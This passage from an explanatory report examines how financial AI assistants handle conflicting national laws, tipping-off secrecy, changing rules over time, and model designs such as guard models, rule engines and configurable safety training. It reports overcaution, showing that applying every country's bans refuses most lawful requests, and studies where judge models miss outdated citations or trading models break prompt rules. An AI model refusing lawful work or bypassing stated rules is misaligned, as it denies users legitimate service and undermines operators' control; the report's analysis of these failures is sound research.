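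A company can avoid the conflict if the European Commission authorises it to comply with the American law. To get authorisation, it must show that disobeying that law would seriously damage its own interests or those of the EU. The Commission considers whether the company has a parent in the foreign country, whether authorities there are investigating it, whether it could reasonably avoid the damage and whether its losses might threaten its survival. No single criterion is essential. The tobacconist's bank could point to its American parent, but making a €5,000 payment would hardly threaten its survival unless the American penalty were very large. An assistant can't obtain an authorisation during a conversation, so the bank would have to apply in advance for this type of payment. The court considered Telekom's apparent failure to apply relevant to whether annulment would be disproportionate.

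The US penalties are much larger than the German ones. Germany can fine a bank up to €500,000 for breaching Article 5, but *One case in thirty years* (Poll, 2026), an opinion article, says that only one German fine procedure has come to light since 1996 and that the authorities dropped it. In the US, Société Générale reached a $1.34 billion settlement in 2018, largely over a credit facility for a Dutch client that dealt with Cuba, according to Squire Patton Boggs. A bank that only wanted to minimise its fines would therefore obey the US. An assistant that learned from how banks usually behave could do the same, which would still be unlawful in Hamburg.

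### New sanctions and other blocking laws

US sanctions can now reach banks with no American owner. Executive Order 14404, which President Trump signed on 1 May 2026, allows the US to sanction foreigners who work in certain sectors of the Cuban economy, and foreign banks that handle significant transactions for people sanctioned under the order. On 5 November OFAC added manufacturing, technology, electronics and the marine sector to the list. Martinez (2026), in *Cubans in Europe Investing in Cuba May Face U.S. Sanctions*, points out that a Cuban-born Spanish citizen could be at risk even if he invested from Spain in euros.

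These are secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealings that American law may not directly prohibit. A 20 November update to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that working in a listed sector puts someone at risk of sanctions but doesn't trigger them automatically. It also says the US doesn't intend to target foreigners in the marine sector for supplying food or medicine to Cuba. A solver that stored the order as a flat ban would report conflicts that don't exist. A German-owned bank has to decide how much risk to accept. If the US sanctioned it, the bank could lose the accounts at American banks that it needs for dollar payments.

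The reason for a refusal also matters more than before. When Baker McKenzie wrote about the order, neither the EU nor the UK had added it to the annex of its blocking law. If that is still true, a German-owned bank probably doesn't breach Article 5 if it refuses a payment solely because of the new order, but it does if it refuses because of the older embargo. An assistant would have to check the annex as it stood on the day of the payment.

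Canada's version, a 1992 order, prohibits Canadian corporations from complying with American measures that restrict trade with Cuba. It adds a duty to notify the Attorney General of communications about such measures from anyone in a position to influence company policy. If an American bank sent its Canadian subsidiary a system prompt that blocked Cuban payments, the subsidiary might have to report the prompt. The law firm Akerman notes that the Canadian mining company Sherritt has announced its exit from Cuba, and that blocking laws may complicate such exits.

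China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 is harder to turn into conditions for software. Article 12 forbids organisations and individuals from carrying out, or helping to carry out, a foreign country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations, and those harmed can sue in Chinese courts. Regulations issued in March 2025 added enforcement details. Software can check the EU annex because it names particular laws, but Article 12 has no such list, and a bank shouldn't leave an assistant to judge whether a measure is discriminatory.

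In Hamburg, the assistant should hold the payment rather than send or reject it. It can tell the tobacconist that a specialist has to review the payment and when she will hear back, then pass the request to the bank's lawyers. The review needs a deadline, because an indefinite delay could itself be a deliberate omission.

### When the law forbids an explanation

Secrecy rules can seem to force an assistant to choose between honesty and the law. For example, the woman in Singapore might find her London bank account frozen and ask the bank's assistant why. If the bank has reported a suspicion of money laundering to the National Crime Agency, telling her could prejudice an investigation.

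If American secrecy rules also applied, withholding the report would satisfy both countries, so there is no true conflict here. British data protection law gives her a right to a copy of her personal data, but it exempts data if disclosing it would be likely to prejudice the detection of crime. British courts also allow the bank to stay silent. In *Shah v HSBC*, a couple claimed more than $300 million in losses after the bank delayed their transfers and would not fully explain why. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2012, holding that the contract implicitly allowed the bank to withhold information that might amount to tipping off.

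The assistant still has to keep the secret without lying. "We have made no report" would be false, and so would "there is a technical fault". "I can't discuss the reasons for account restrictions" is true, but it could reveal the report if the assistant used it only for customers the bank had reported.

Suppose that of 100 customers with frozen accounts, 60 have expired identity documents, 25 may be victims of fraud and 15 are the subject of a report. If the assistant explains the freeze only to the other 85, a customer who knows this can be certain that a refusal means a report. If it also refuses the possible fraud victims, the probability falls to 15 in 40, or 37.5%. If it refuses everyone, the probability falls to 15%, but 60 people don't learn that they only need to upload a new passport.

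The bank can reduce this problem by basing each statement on facts that don't depend on the report. For example, it could ask every customer with an expired passport for a new one, including those it has reported. The assistant can also tell all customers which of their payments are on hold, how to complain and how to ask for money for essentials. American rules can allow this because they make the report and anything that would reveal it confidential, but not the underlying transactions.

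The safest option is to give the model no access to the report. The assistant can then truthfully say that it can't see the reason for the freeze, and questioning can't extract the report from it. If the model does have the report, "I don't know why" would be a lie, though "I can't discuss it" would still be true. The surrounding software also has to treat customers consistently, because transferring only reported customers to a special team would reveal that they had been reported.

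A general-purpose assistant with no access to the bank's records can explain that banks freeze accounts for many reasons and that the law sometimes forbids them to say which. If the bank's own assistant said this, it might sound like a hint unless every customer with a frozen account got the same explanation.

### A derivative in one country, a bet in another

Countries can also disagree about what a product is. An event contract pays a fixed sum if a specified event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Before fees, someone who buys a $1 contract on an election result for 40 cents gains 60 cents if she is right and loses 40 cents if she is wrong.

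In the US, Kalshi lists event contracts as derivatives under CFTC supervision, but several states regard its sports contracts as unlicensed gambling. In 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey sided with Kalshi, while another in Maryland sided with the state. In February 2026 the CFTC supported the exchanges in a court brief, arguing that federal law gives it exclusive authority. To answer a question about a contract on a football match, the assistant therefore needs to know the user's state and the latest ruling there, as well as her country.

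Britain regulates event contracts differently depending on the event, so no single British rule fits them all. A contract on who will win a match or an election is normally a bet, and a company that offers it needs a licence from the Gambling Commission. A contract with the same payoff on whether a share index will rise is a binary option, which the FCA has banned firms from selling to retail customers since April 2019.

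Singapore blocked the prediction market Polymarket in January 2025 as an unlicensed gambling site. People who gamble with an unlicensed operator from Singapore can face a fine of up to S$10,000, six months in prison or both. For the woman's CFD, the location of her account mattered more than her own location, but betting on Polymarket while visiting Singapore could expose her to a criminal penalty. An agent that applied the rules of the account's country to every product could therefore lead her to break the law.

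These rules don't conflict, because nobody requires her to buy an event contract and she can follow all three countries' rules by waiting until she gets home and using a licensed operator. But how each country classifies the product also determines which licence the assistant should look for, which warning applies and whether "investment" is a fair description. The assistant should therefore classify the product separately in each country before comparing their rules. If it searched only Singapore's securities laws, it might find no ban on event contracts and conclude that they were allowed.

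### Whether to follow the strictest rule

Many companies would like to avoid these comparisons by applying the strictest rule to everyone. This works well in the margin example. If a provider required the British margin from everyone, Singapore customers could still trade, though they would have to put down more money.

An assistant that applies every country's bans to all users refuses more lawful requests as the company adds countries. Suppose each country independently prohibits 10% of the products that users ask about. With *n* countries, the assistant allows 0.9ⁿ of all requests and refuses 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ of those that are lawful in the user's own country.

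| Countries served | Products allowed in all of them | Lawful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 73% | 19% |
| 10 | 35% | 61% |
| 30 | 4% | 95% |

If the assistant applied all 30 countries' bans to every user, it would refuse almost everything, even though each user's own country prohibits only a tenth of the products. Real bans overlap, so it would refuse less in practice. If all 30 countries banned the same products, it would refuse no lawful requests.

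A company can refuse fewer lawful requests by considering only the countries whose law might apply to the user. For the woman in Singapore, that means at most three countries, so on these assumptions the company would refuse 19% of the requests that were lawful under the one rulebook that applied.

Some pairs of rules also can't be ranked by strictness. A 20% margin is stricter than a 10% margin, but it isn't obvious whether a ban on bonuses is stricter than a test of the customer's knowledge. Warnings are even harder to rank, because neither the British nor the Singapore warning about CFD losses suits the other country. In a true conflict, the tobacconist's bank has no stricter rule to follow, because the embargo is stricter about paying the cigar exporter and the blocking statute is stricter about refusing to pay.

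Applying one strict rule everywhere makes the most sense when the assistant doesn't know the user's country or can't undo a mistake. A single rule is easy to explain to staff and to test, and users gain nothing by lying about their location. It can also be cheaper than building a version for each country. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for a related pattern, in which companies often adopt EU standards worldwide because running several versions would cost them more. These arguments are strongest when the strict rule burdens users little, as with an extra warning that is accurate everywhere, and weaker when it denies a user in Chicago a product that is legal there because someone in Singapore can't buy it.

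### The alternatives

An assistant could follow the rules of the customer's country instead. That fits most conduct rules, which exist to protect the customer, but someone still has to decide which country counts as the customer's. Under the tests for when a country's law applies to a conversation, the woman's residence, location and account point to different countries for different rules. This approach can also hide a conflict. The tobacconist lives in Germany, where the payment is lawful, so the assistant would send it without noticing the American embargo.

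If the assistant followed the rules of the firm's home country, the firm would have only one rulebook to maintain. The EU allows something close to this. An investment firm authorised in one member state can serve customers in the others, and its home regulator is responsible for most supervision. This depends on member states having agreed to common rules and to accept each other's supervision. Without such an agreement, a British regulator has no reason to treat compliance with Bahamian law as sufficient for a firm in the Bahamas, and firms have an incentive to move wherever the rules are weakest.

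Regulators sometimes accept compliance with a foreign rule in place of their own. The CFTC calls this substituted compliance and lets some foreign swap dealers follow home-country rules that it has found comparable to its own. The EU makes similar "equivalence" decisions and can end them. It let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse in June 2019 during a wider political dispute, though Swiss trading rules had not worsened. An assistant can look up whether a decision is in force and which duties it covers, but it can't decide for itself that two rules are similar enough.

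The remaining option is to stop and ask a person. This is right for a true conflict, because people who can be held accountable should decide which law to break or whether to apply for an exemption. It is a poor response to ordinary differences because it is slow and expensive. If a bank's assistant handles 100,000 payments a day and refers one in a thousand, staff have 100 cases to review, which takes 50 hours a day at half an hour each. A model that wrongly flagged solvable cases as impossible as often as the one in the Taiwanese study would add many more hours.

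The assistant should therefore look first for an action that satisfies every applicable rule, then for a licence, exemption or equivalence decision already in force, and refer the request to a reviewer only if both searches fail. The reviewer should receive the facts, the text and date of each rule, and the solver's list of conflicting conditions. For the tobacconist, that list would contain the embargo, Article 5 and the assumption that the bank has no other reason to refuse, so a lawyer could check that assumption in a few minutes.

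## How to keep up when the rules change

The American permission that might have covered the tobacconist's payment ended on 30 September 2026, so her bank's assistant has to use the right version of a rule, as well as the right country's rules. One change in the law can have several dates.

### Five dates

A rule usually enters into force some time after a parliament or regulator adopts it. Some rules then allow a transition period in which existing firms can continue under the old arrangements. Which version applies normally depends on the fact date, when the relevant sale or payment took place. It depends on the date of the question only if the user is asking about the present.

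British rules on crypto exchange-traded notes (ETNs) changed in 2025. These notes are debt securities that trade on an exchange and follow the price of a cryptoasset such as bitcoin. The FCA banned firms from selling them to retail customers in January 2021. On 31 July 2025, its board approved ending the ban, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA opens retail access to crypto ETNs* (2025). The FCA published a press release under the same headline the next day, but the release's notes gave 8 October as the date of the change (FCA, 2025). For almost ten weeks, an assistant that searched the web could have found the regulator's headline and wrongly told a customer that she could already buy the notes. The FCA's *Information for firms looking to offer crypto exchange traded notes* gives the date as "8 October" with no year, which could also confuse software.

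Suppose the woman in Singapore asks in December 2026 whether her London broker should have sold her a crypto ETN in September 2025. The new rule is in force when she asks, and the FCA had already adopted it by September 2025, but the ban still applied on the day of the sale. If she was a retail customer, the broker broke the rules. A sale in November 2025 could have been lawful if the note was on the FCA's Official List and traded on a recognised British exchange.

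MiCA, the EU's regulation on cryptoassets, had a transition period that ended on different dates in different countries. A firm that lawfully provided crypto services before 30 December 2024 could continue without a MiCA licence until 1 July 2026 or until a regulator granted or refused it one, whichever came first. Member states could shorten this period. ESMA's *List of grandfathering periods decided by Member States under Article 143* (2024) gives six months for the Netherlands, twelve for Germany and eighteen for France. On 1 October 2025, an unlicensed firm could therefore have been operating lawfully in Paris and unlawfully in Amsterdam. Some countries added a condition, such as Italy, where a firm could use the transition only if it applied for a licence by 30 December 2025.

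ESMA has also revised the list, extending Spain's period from twelve months in the January 2025 version to eighteen in an update on 1 December 2025 (Lakeman, Arizón and Pizeta, *MiCA cliff edge risk in Spain mitigated as ESMA updates list*, 2025). An assistant that had saved the earlier figure would have given customers a deadline for unlicensed firms in Spain that was six months too early. The answer has been simpler since 1 July 2026. Any firm that provides these services to EU clients without a licence breaches EU law, with a narrow exception for clients who approach a foreign firm themselves (ESMA, *Statement on the End of Transitional Periods under MiCA*, 2026).

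The UK's crypto regime isn't fully in force yet. The Treasury made *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Cryptoassets) Regulations 2026* on 4 February 2026. They took effect three weeks later, but only for preparatory steps such as letting the FCA write rules and decide applications. Firms have been able to apply since 30 September, and the regime takes full effect on 25 October 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Crypto Regulation Gets Underway* (2026).

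*FCA launches 'landmark' crypto regime* (Brearley, 2026) reported that firms could apply, but its headline was misleading. An assistant that relied on the headline might tell a British customer that the new protections already cover her. Until October 2027, the FCA oversees only promotions and money-laundering controls in crypto (*FCA publishes landmark crypto rules*, International Adviser, 2026). The regulations may also change before they take full effect, because the Treasury has proposed amendments in *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Cryptoassets) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*.

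### Law that is newer than the model

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, measured how much a model's training cutoff affects its answers to legal questions and tested whether retrieval fixes the problem. They had a Gemini model generate 697 questions from old and new versions of six German statutes, including the Income Tax Act and the Commercial Code. Two senior law students and a lawyer checked them and kept 312.

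Of these, 115 depended on amendments made after 1 November 2024. In one example, a tenant emails his landlord in February 2025 to object to the termination of his lease. The landlord replies that the objection needed a handwritten signature. That was true until 1 January 2025, when the law began to accept an email.

Prior and colleagues put these questions to two models whose training data ended before the amendments, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each model answered from memory, with web search, and with each of two retrieval systems that filtered the law by date. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192. The table shows the percentage of answers with full marks for the legal outcome and for applying the right version of the law.

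| Setting | ChatGPT-5.1: outcome | ChatGPT-5.1: version | Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7: version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 40.0 | 13.9 | 24.3 | 5.2 |
| Web search | 47.0 | 16.5 | 63.5 | 55.7 |
| Date filter, search by meaning | 83.5 | 74.8 | 87.0 | 70.4 |
| Date filter, table of contents | 83.5 | 73.0 | 83.5 | 71.3 |

Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, such as valid or invalid, so 40% is worse than guessing. This makes sense because the questions were chosen so that the old and new rules give different outcomes, and a model that confidently applies the old rule will usually get them wrong. The prompt told the models to answer only from the legal texts provided and to refuse if they lacked information. In the memory-only setting they had no texts, yet Claude refused 22 of the 115 questions and ChatGPT refused none.

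The date filter works as follows:

1. The user asks a question that contains a date.
2. Ordinary software finds the date by matching a pattern. It then excludes every version of every provision that was not in force on that date.
3. The model names the statute that probably applies.
4. One system converts the question and the remaining legal text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the six passages closest to the question. The other shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose the provisions.
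5. The software gives the model the full text of the chosen provisions.
6. The model answers.

The two ways of choosing provisions performed about equally well. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter on a subset of the questions, accuracy fell substantially, so much of the gain came from the filter. Even with the filter, only about half of the answers got full marks for legal reasoning, though more than 80% reached the right outcome.

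The other 197 questions required an older version of the law. In one, an auditor negligently approves a company's accounts in March 2020 and causes a loss of €1.2 million. Today the company could recover all of it, but the auditor's liability was then capped at €1 million. On the questions that needed only one provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time from memory, 64% with web search and about 80% with the date filter. Web search didn't help ChatGPT-5.2, which scored 50% without it and 47% with it, but the filter raised its score to 73%. DeepSeek V3.2's best score was 50%.

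With web search, models scored 20 to 24 points higher on questions about events after October 2014 than on questions about earlier events. Prior and colleagues attribute this to search engines favouring recent pages. They found no significant difference in the other settings.

All five models are now old. A current model may have learned these amendments in training, so the percentages are a poor guide to how it would answer the same questions. It would still have the same problem with rules adopted after its own training cutoff.

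The test was also easier for the filter than real use would be, because every question contained a date. Users often give no date, or several. Suppose the landlord had sent his notice on 20 December 2024 and the tenant had objected by email on 20 January 2025. According to the reference answer, the date of the objection determines which rule applies, so the email would be valid. Software that picked the first date in the message would retrieve the old rule and give the wrong answer.

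### Which event fixes the version

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out from the facts of a case which version of the law applies. China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced several earlier statutes. New laws usually don't apply to past events, so a court in 2023 might still have to apply the old law to a guarantee given in 2016. There are exceptions, such as when the new law fills a gap or protects people's rights better.

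The researchers collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the old statutes and half the Civil Code. In each of four runs, they sampled 100 cases of each type, gave models the facts and claims but not the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied.

A provision counted as correct only if it and its version matched the judgment. The score was the number of correct provisions divided by the number that either the model or the court selected. If the court relied on two provisions and the model listed three, one of them correct, the score would be one in four, or 25%.

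All nine models in the main test, when set to reason at length, scored above 70% on cases governed by the Civil Code and below 25% on cases governed by the old law. The table shows four of these models, and its last column gives their scores on old-law cases after the researchers reminded them to consider when events happened and whether the law applied retroactively.

| Model | New law applies (%) | Old law applies (%) | Old law, with reminder (%) |
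|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 23.7 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3 | 13.5 | 47.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6 | 9.2 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 1.4 | 11.3 |

Newer models do better but still score much lower on old-law cases than on new-law cases. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 33% and 41% on old-law cases, depending on how much it reasoned, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 28% and 32%. Both scored about 67% to 74% on new-law cases.

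The models mostly seemed to have the legal knowledge they needed. When Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or the earlier statute, they were right at least 88% of the time. They also scored above 80% on questions about when each version applies. But when they analysed a case, they tended to cite the Civil Code even when the earlier statute applied. This mistake accounted for 69% to 94% of their errors, while the opposite mistake accounted for at most 14%.

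Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 3% at every setting, while GPT-5.4 rose from 2% to 24%. A small Qwen model scored 2% with reasoning on and 29% with it off, higher than any of the nine models scored when reasoning at length. The reminder to think about dates helped most reasoning models far more, although it contained no legal rule and no hint about the case. It raised Gemini's score from 13.5% to 47.4%, which suggests that the models' main problem is not missing knowledge. They probably assume the current law applies and don't check.

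This explanation is tentative for two reasons. First, the knowledge tests were easier than the cases because they offered only a few options, and a model could score 50% by guessing between two statutes. Some of the remaining errors could therefore have occurred because the models didn't know the old provisions. Second, Huang and colleagues tested the reminder only on old-law cases. It may have made the models favour old law in general, which would cause new mistakes where the Civil Code applies. An operator that adds a similar reminder to a system prompt should test it on both old-law and Civil Code questions.

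The equal split between old and new law was also artificial. Most people who ask an assistant about money want to know the current rule, so a preference for newer law will usually be harmless. That preference matters more for complaints about past sales, tax returns for earlier years and disputes over old contracts.

Models often get the version of a law wrong when they must name it from memory. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models nine tasks about time in Chinese law. In one task, the models had to name the version of a given statute that was in force on a given date. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 60.6%, and letting GPT-5.4 reason lowered its score from 60.0% to 58.6%. In 85% of errors, on average, the model named the right statute but gave the wrong version label or left it out.

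Models did much better when the question supplied the version and asked only whether it was in force on a certain date. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on that task and Gemini 93%. GPT-5.4 also counted the days between two events correctly 98% of the time. An assistant should therefore get the version and its dates from a database and use the model to work with those dates.

### Checking whether a source is out of date

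An operator could also have a second model check whether an answer cites a rule that has since been replaced. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested four models in this role, using internet technical standards instead of laws because the publisher records exactly which standard replaced which.

Each judge read an answer that cited an outdated standard, together with the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents. When the judges also had a correct record of which documents had been replaced, they caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in that record would have caught all 48.

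Real records have gaps, so the researchers removed half the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the incomplete record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

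The incomplete record wrongly listed the old standards as in force, and the judges often followed it over the documents they were given. Changing the wording to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't stop them from missing replaced standards. A warning that the record might omit replacements worked for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5, for example, wrongly flagged 8 of 48 older standards that a later document had updated but not replaced, compared with none when it relied on the record.

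An operator would catch more outdated citations by having software look up each citation in the record while the judge reads only the documents. With the incomplete record, the lookup would catch 24 of the 48 outdated citations and Gemini would catch 23 of the other 24, for a total of 47. Gemini caught only 25 when it had both the documents and the incomplete record. The drawback is that someone has to review the false alarms.

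The results may not carry over fully to financial rules. A new internet standard usually repeats much of the old one's title and summary, so it is easy to recognise as a replacement, but a regulator's amendment may be a few lines that replace words in a much longer rule.

Shah and colleagues also cite 2025 research in which models tried to merge such amendments into statutes. The result matched the correct text exactly in 50% of cases with one amendment and 21% of cases with a chain of them. A mismatch could be a harmless difference in punctuation or a wrong number in a margin rule. Operators should use an official consolidated text where one exists, and have a person check any text that a model has merged.

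### An update procedure

These results suggest a procedure for a financial assistant, although none of the studies tested all of it or used it on financial conduct rules.

**Keep every version.** When a rule changes, the operator adds the new text to a store and keeps the old text. Each entry has its own start and end date, country, product and category of customer. For crypto products sold to British retail customers, the entries might look like this:

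| Rule | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Firms may not sell crypto ETNs | January 2021 | 8 October 2025 |
| Firms may sell crypto ETNs that meet the listing conditions | 8 October 2025 | None set |
| Firms may not sell crypto derivatives | January 2021 | None set |

The last entry needs its own row because the FCA lifted only part of the 2021 ban. If an update recorded "crypto ban lifted", the assistant would wrongly say that a British customer could buy a CFD on bitcoin.

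**Each entry should show when the change was added to the store**, as well as when the rule took effect. If a customer complains that the assistant gave the wrong end date for Spain's transition, the operator can then check whether the assistant answered before or after ESMA's update was added. The entry should also include any conditions on a transition, such as Italy's deadline for applications.

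The software filters versions by the fact date, keeping any that started on or before that date and ended after it. A sale on 7 October 2025 matches the ban, and a sale on 8 October matches the new rule. If the software counted the ban's end date, 8 October, as part of the old period, a sale that day would match both. When a message contains several dates or none, the assistant should ask when the relevant event happened, or answer for each version if there are only two.

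**Answers should have an expiry date.** The assistant should say when the operator last checked the rule and mention any scheduled change to it. For example, an answer given in December 2026 about a British crypto platform should mention the change scheduled for 25 October 2027. If an agent has a standing instruction to trade, its software should also check the rule again immediately before each order.

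**Retesting after each change.** After replacing policy text or retraining the model, the operator can ask the same question twice, with the facts dated just before the rule change and then just after it. Only the answer for the later date should follow the new rule. The operator should also repeat some questions about other countries and products to check that the update hasn't altered those answers.

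How often the operator needs to check for changes depends on how much notice regulators give. The FCA approved the ETN change 69 days before it took effect, so monthly checks would have caught it in time if the store accepted rules not yet in force. Monthly checks would probably have missed the start of single-stock perpetual futures in the US, because Kalshi opened trading on the day the CFTC announced its decision. On average, they would catch an unannounced change about 15 days late. If a rule changes this way once a year and users ask about it at a steady rate, about 4% of the answers will be out of date. Daily checks would reduce this to about 0.1%.

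### Where the procedure breaks down

The operator may not be able to get the right text. Germany has no official, machine-readable archive of past versions of its statutes, so Prior and colleagues used a private website. The UK government's legislation site has the 2026 crypto regulations only as originally made. If the proposed amendments become law before the site adds a revised version, a store that copies the page will contain outdated text with a trustworthy label. Similarly, ESMA warns that some of the transition periods on its list may not yet be part of national law.

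A model may not use the right text even when it is in the prompt. *BLT* (2023) gave models amended versions of American statutes and asked them to quote a particular provision. Claude 2.1 returned the original wording, presumably from memory, in 17 of 1,000 trials. That model is very old and the rate was low, but an operator can easily check for the same error by comparing each quotation with the stored text.

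Choosing the fact date can require legal judgement. Under China's transitional rules, if a contract was made before the Civil Code took effect but partly carried out afterwards, the Code governs disputes about the later part, so using the contract's date would select the wrong law. A financial assistant could face the same difficulty if a customer opened a leveraged position under one margin rule and the broker closed it under another. Huang and colleagues note that filtering by date alone can't settle such cases, because someone first has to decide which event matters.

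The hardest changes to detect are those that leave the text of the rule unchanged. In March 2024 the FCA announced in a statement that it would not object if recognised exchanges created a market for crypto ETNs aimed at professional investors. Software that looked only for new wording in the rulebook could have missed this change. Similarly, ESMA's 2025 guidelines gave a narrow reading of MiCA's exception for clients who approach a foreign firm, without changing the regulation itself.

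Court judgments cause a further problem for the date filter. In Australia and Britain, a judgment normally states what the law already meant, so it applies to earlier events as well. For example, the High Court's 2021 decision against Westpac concerned calls that the bank's staff had made years before. It left the wording of the Australian definition of personal advice unchanged but gave banks a much clearer idea of what the definition covered. If a customer asked about a similar call from 2015, a filter that removed everything published after 2015 would hide the most important source. The store therefore has to record which events each judgment or piece of guidance covers, and a lawyer will usually need to decide that.

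## How country-dependent behaviour is built into a model

Storing the right rule for the right date helps the woman in Singapore only if the assistant's answers and orders depend on that rule. Developers can make them depend on it by changing the model's weights, adding text to its prompt or surrounding the model with other software.

### The goal in symbols

Let *x* be a user's request, together with any relevant facts about her, such as whether she is a retail customer. Let *j* be the country whose rules apply and *t* the fact date. L(x, j, t) is the set of answers that are both accurate and lawful for that request, country and date. The model is a policy π, which gives each possible answer *y* a probability, written π(y | x, j, t). It should meet two conditions:

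1. The model gives only answers in L(x, j, t).
2. If L(x, j, t) and L(x, k, s) contain the same answers, the model responds in the same way for country *k* on date *s* as for country *j* on date *t*.

"What is margin?" has the same acceptable answers in Britain and Singapore, so the country should make no difference. The model has to change its answer to "How much could I lose?" because only the British account limits a customer's loss to the money in it. For some questions, the acceptable answers in the two countries overlap but aren't identical. For example, telling customers in both countries to put down the British minimum margin would satisfy both countries' rules, but a Singapore customer may be able to put down less, and a more useful answer would tell her so.

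Training can't guarantee either condition, but it can reward a model for getting close. One suitable objective is to choose the π that maximises

E[U(x, y) − λ·B(x, y, j, t)] − μ·E[D(π(· | x, j, t), π(· | x, k, s))]

E means an average. U is the answer's usefulness, from 0 to 1, and B is 1 if the answer falls outside L(x, j, t) and 0 otherwise. D measures how much the model's responses differ between two countries or dates, averaged only over pairs with the same acceptable answers. The formula rewards useful answers and penalises both unacceptable answers and changes in response that the law doesn't justify.

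The numbers λ and μ set the size of the two penalties. A refusal usually breaks no rule but isn't useful, so it scores zero. An answer with a usefulness of 0.8 and a probability *p* of being unacceptable scores 0.8 − λ*p* on average. The model should therefore refuse when *p* is above 80% if λ is 1, or above 4% if λ is 20. A high μ discourages irrelevant changes, such as giving users in one country less detail, but it may also teach the model to ignore the country when it matters. The training methods described below have terms that resemble U and B, but none has a term like D.

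### Four designs

A developer could train a separate version of the model for each country. The cheapest way is usually to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the main model unchanged. One model can also serve every country if software puts the relevant rulebook into its prompt. A guard model can check each answer before the user sees it. When the assistant takes actions such as placing orders, a rule engine can block an order that breaks a rule. A rule engine is ordinary software that compares facts with fixed conditions.

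| Design | Input | Cost of a rule change | Typical failure | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or adapter per country | The request, after software picks the country's version | Retrain and retest that version | An old rule stays in the weights, or software loads the wrong version | Hard, because nobody can read the rule in the weights |
| One model with the rulebook as text | The request and the rules in force | Edit the text | The model overlooks or misapplies a rule | The text is easy to read, but its effect on the answer isn't |
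| Guard model | The request, the draft answer and a policy | Edit the policy or retrain, depending on the guard | It misses breaches or blocks lawful answers | Moderate, because a guard can name the rule but may be wrong |
| Rule engine | Structured facts, such as margin and customer category | Rewrite and test the code | It relies on a missing or outdated fact | Easy, because staff can read the rule and replay the decision |

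An adapter works well for a country with many users and stable rules. It works less well for comparing countries, because a model with the British adapter has had no extra training on Singapore's rules. A company that serves 30 countries also has to retrain or retest 30 adapters whenever it replaces the main model.

Rules in the prompt are much easier to change, but the model may not follow them. In the ReguSim trading test, even current models placed some orders that broke the market rules in their prompts.

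A rule engine would have stopped those orders, but its protection is limited. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI safeguards, points out that a safeguard can stop only events that the system controls and can base its decisions only on the information it observes. The engine could block the assistant from submitting an order with too little margin, but it couldn't stop the woman from reading a wrong answer and placing the trade herself on the broker's website. In the paper's model, the world can also change without the system's record changing. If the broker reclassified her as a retail customer and the engine still had "professional" on file, it would approve an order with too much leverage.

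An operator can combine the designs. For a CFD order from London, the prompt could contain the British rules so the model can explain them, a guard could check for the loss warning, and an engine could reject a share CFD with a margin below 20%.

### Training a model to follow different rules

Developers usually train a model to refuse the same things for everyone. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) instead trained one model to follow whichever safety configuration appeared in its system prompt. A configuration describes in ordinary language what the model may and may not produce. The rules concerned content such as violence and hate speech, not finance, but the method would suit any rules that vary between users.

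The training data had to include the same request under configurations that allowed it and configurations that didn't. The researchers produced it as follows:

1. They sorted harmful content into eight risk categories. Each category can be allowed or forbidden, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Ten templates turned these into 2,560 written configurations.
2. A GPT-4 classifier labelled the risks in each training request. Software then paired the request with four configurations. One allowed no risks, one allowed some of the risks in the request, one allowed all of them and more, and one overlapped with them only partly or not at all.
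3. GPT-4o and a version of it without most of its safety training wrote several answers to each request.
4. AI judges gave each answer an error score. An answer got a small penalty for each allowed risk it contained, a medium penalty for not addressing the request and a large penalty for each forbidden risk.
5. The researchers paired an answer that contained no forbidden risk with one that had a higher error score. They then trained the model to prefer the better answer, using 122,000 such pairs.

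Suppose a user asks for a violent scene, and refusing carries a penalty of 1 under either configuration. If the configuration allows violence, writing the scene carries a penalty of 0.1, so the model learns to write it. If the configuration forbids violence, writing the scene carries a penalty of 3, so the model learns to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues tested the result by having a judge rate each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1. The rating counted as positive if the answer followed the configuration and negative if it violated it, and the model's score was the average. A model that refused everything would score zero. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B with the configuration in its prompt, the same model after the training, and the trained model with a filter that substituted a refusal for any answer it flagged as a violation. The unseen configurations involved risk categories that the researchers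 had left out of training.

| | Score | Helpful and compliant | Helpful but violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seen configurations** | | | |
| Prompt only | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% |
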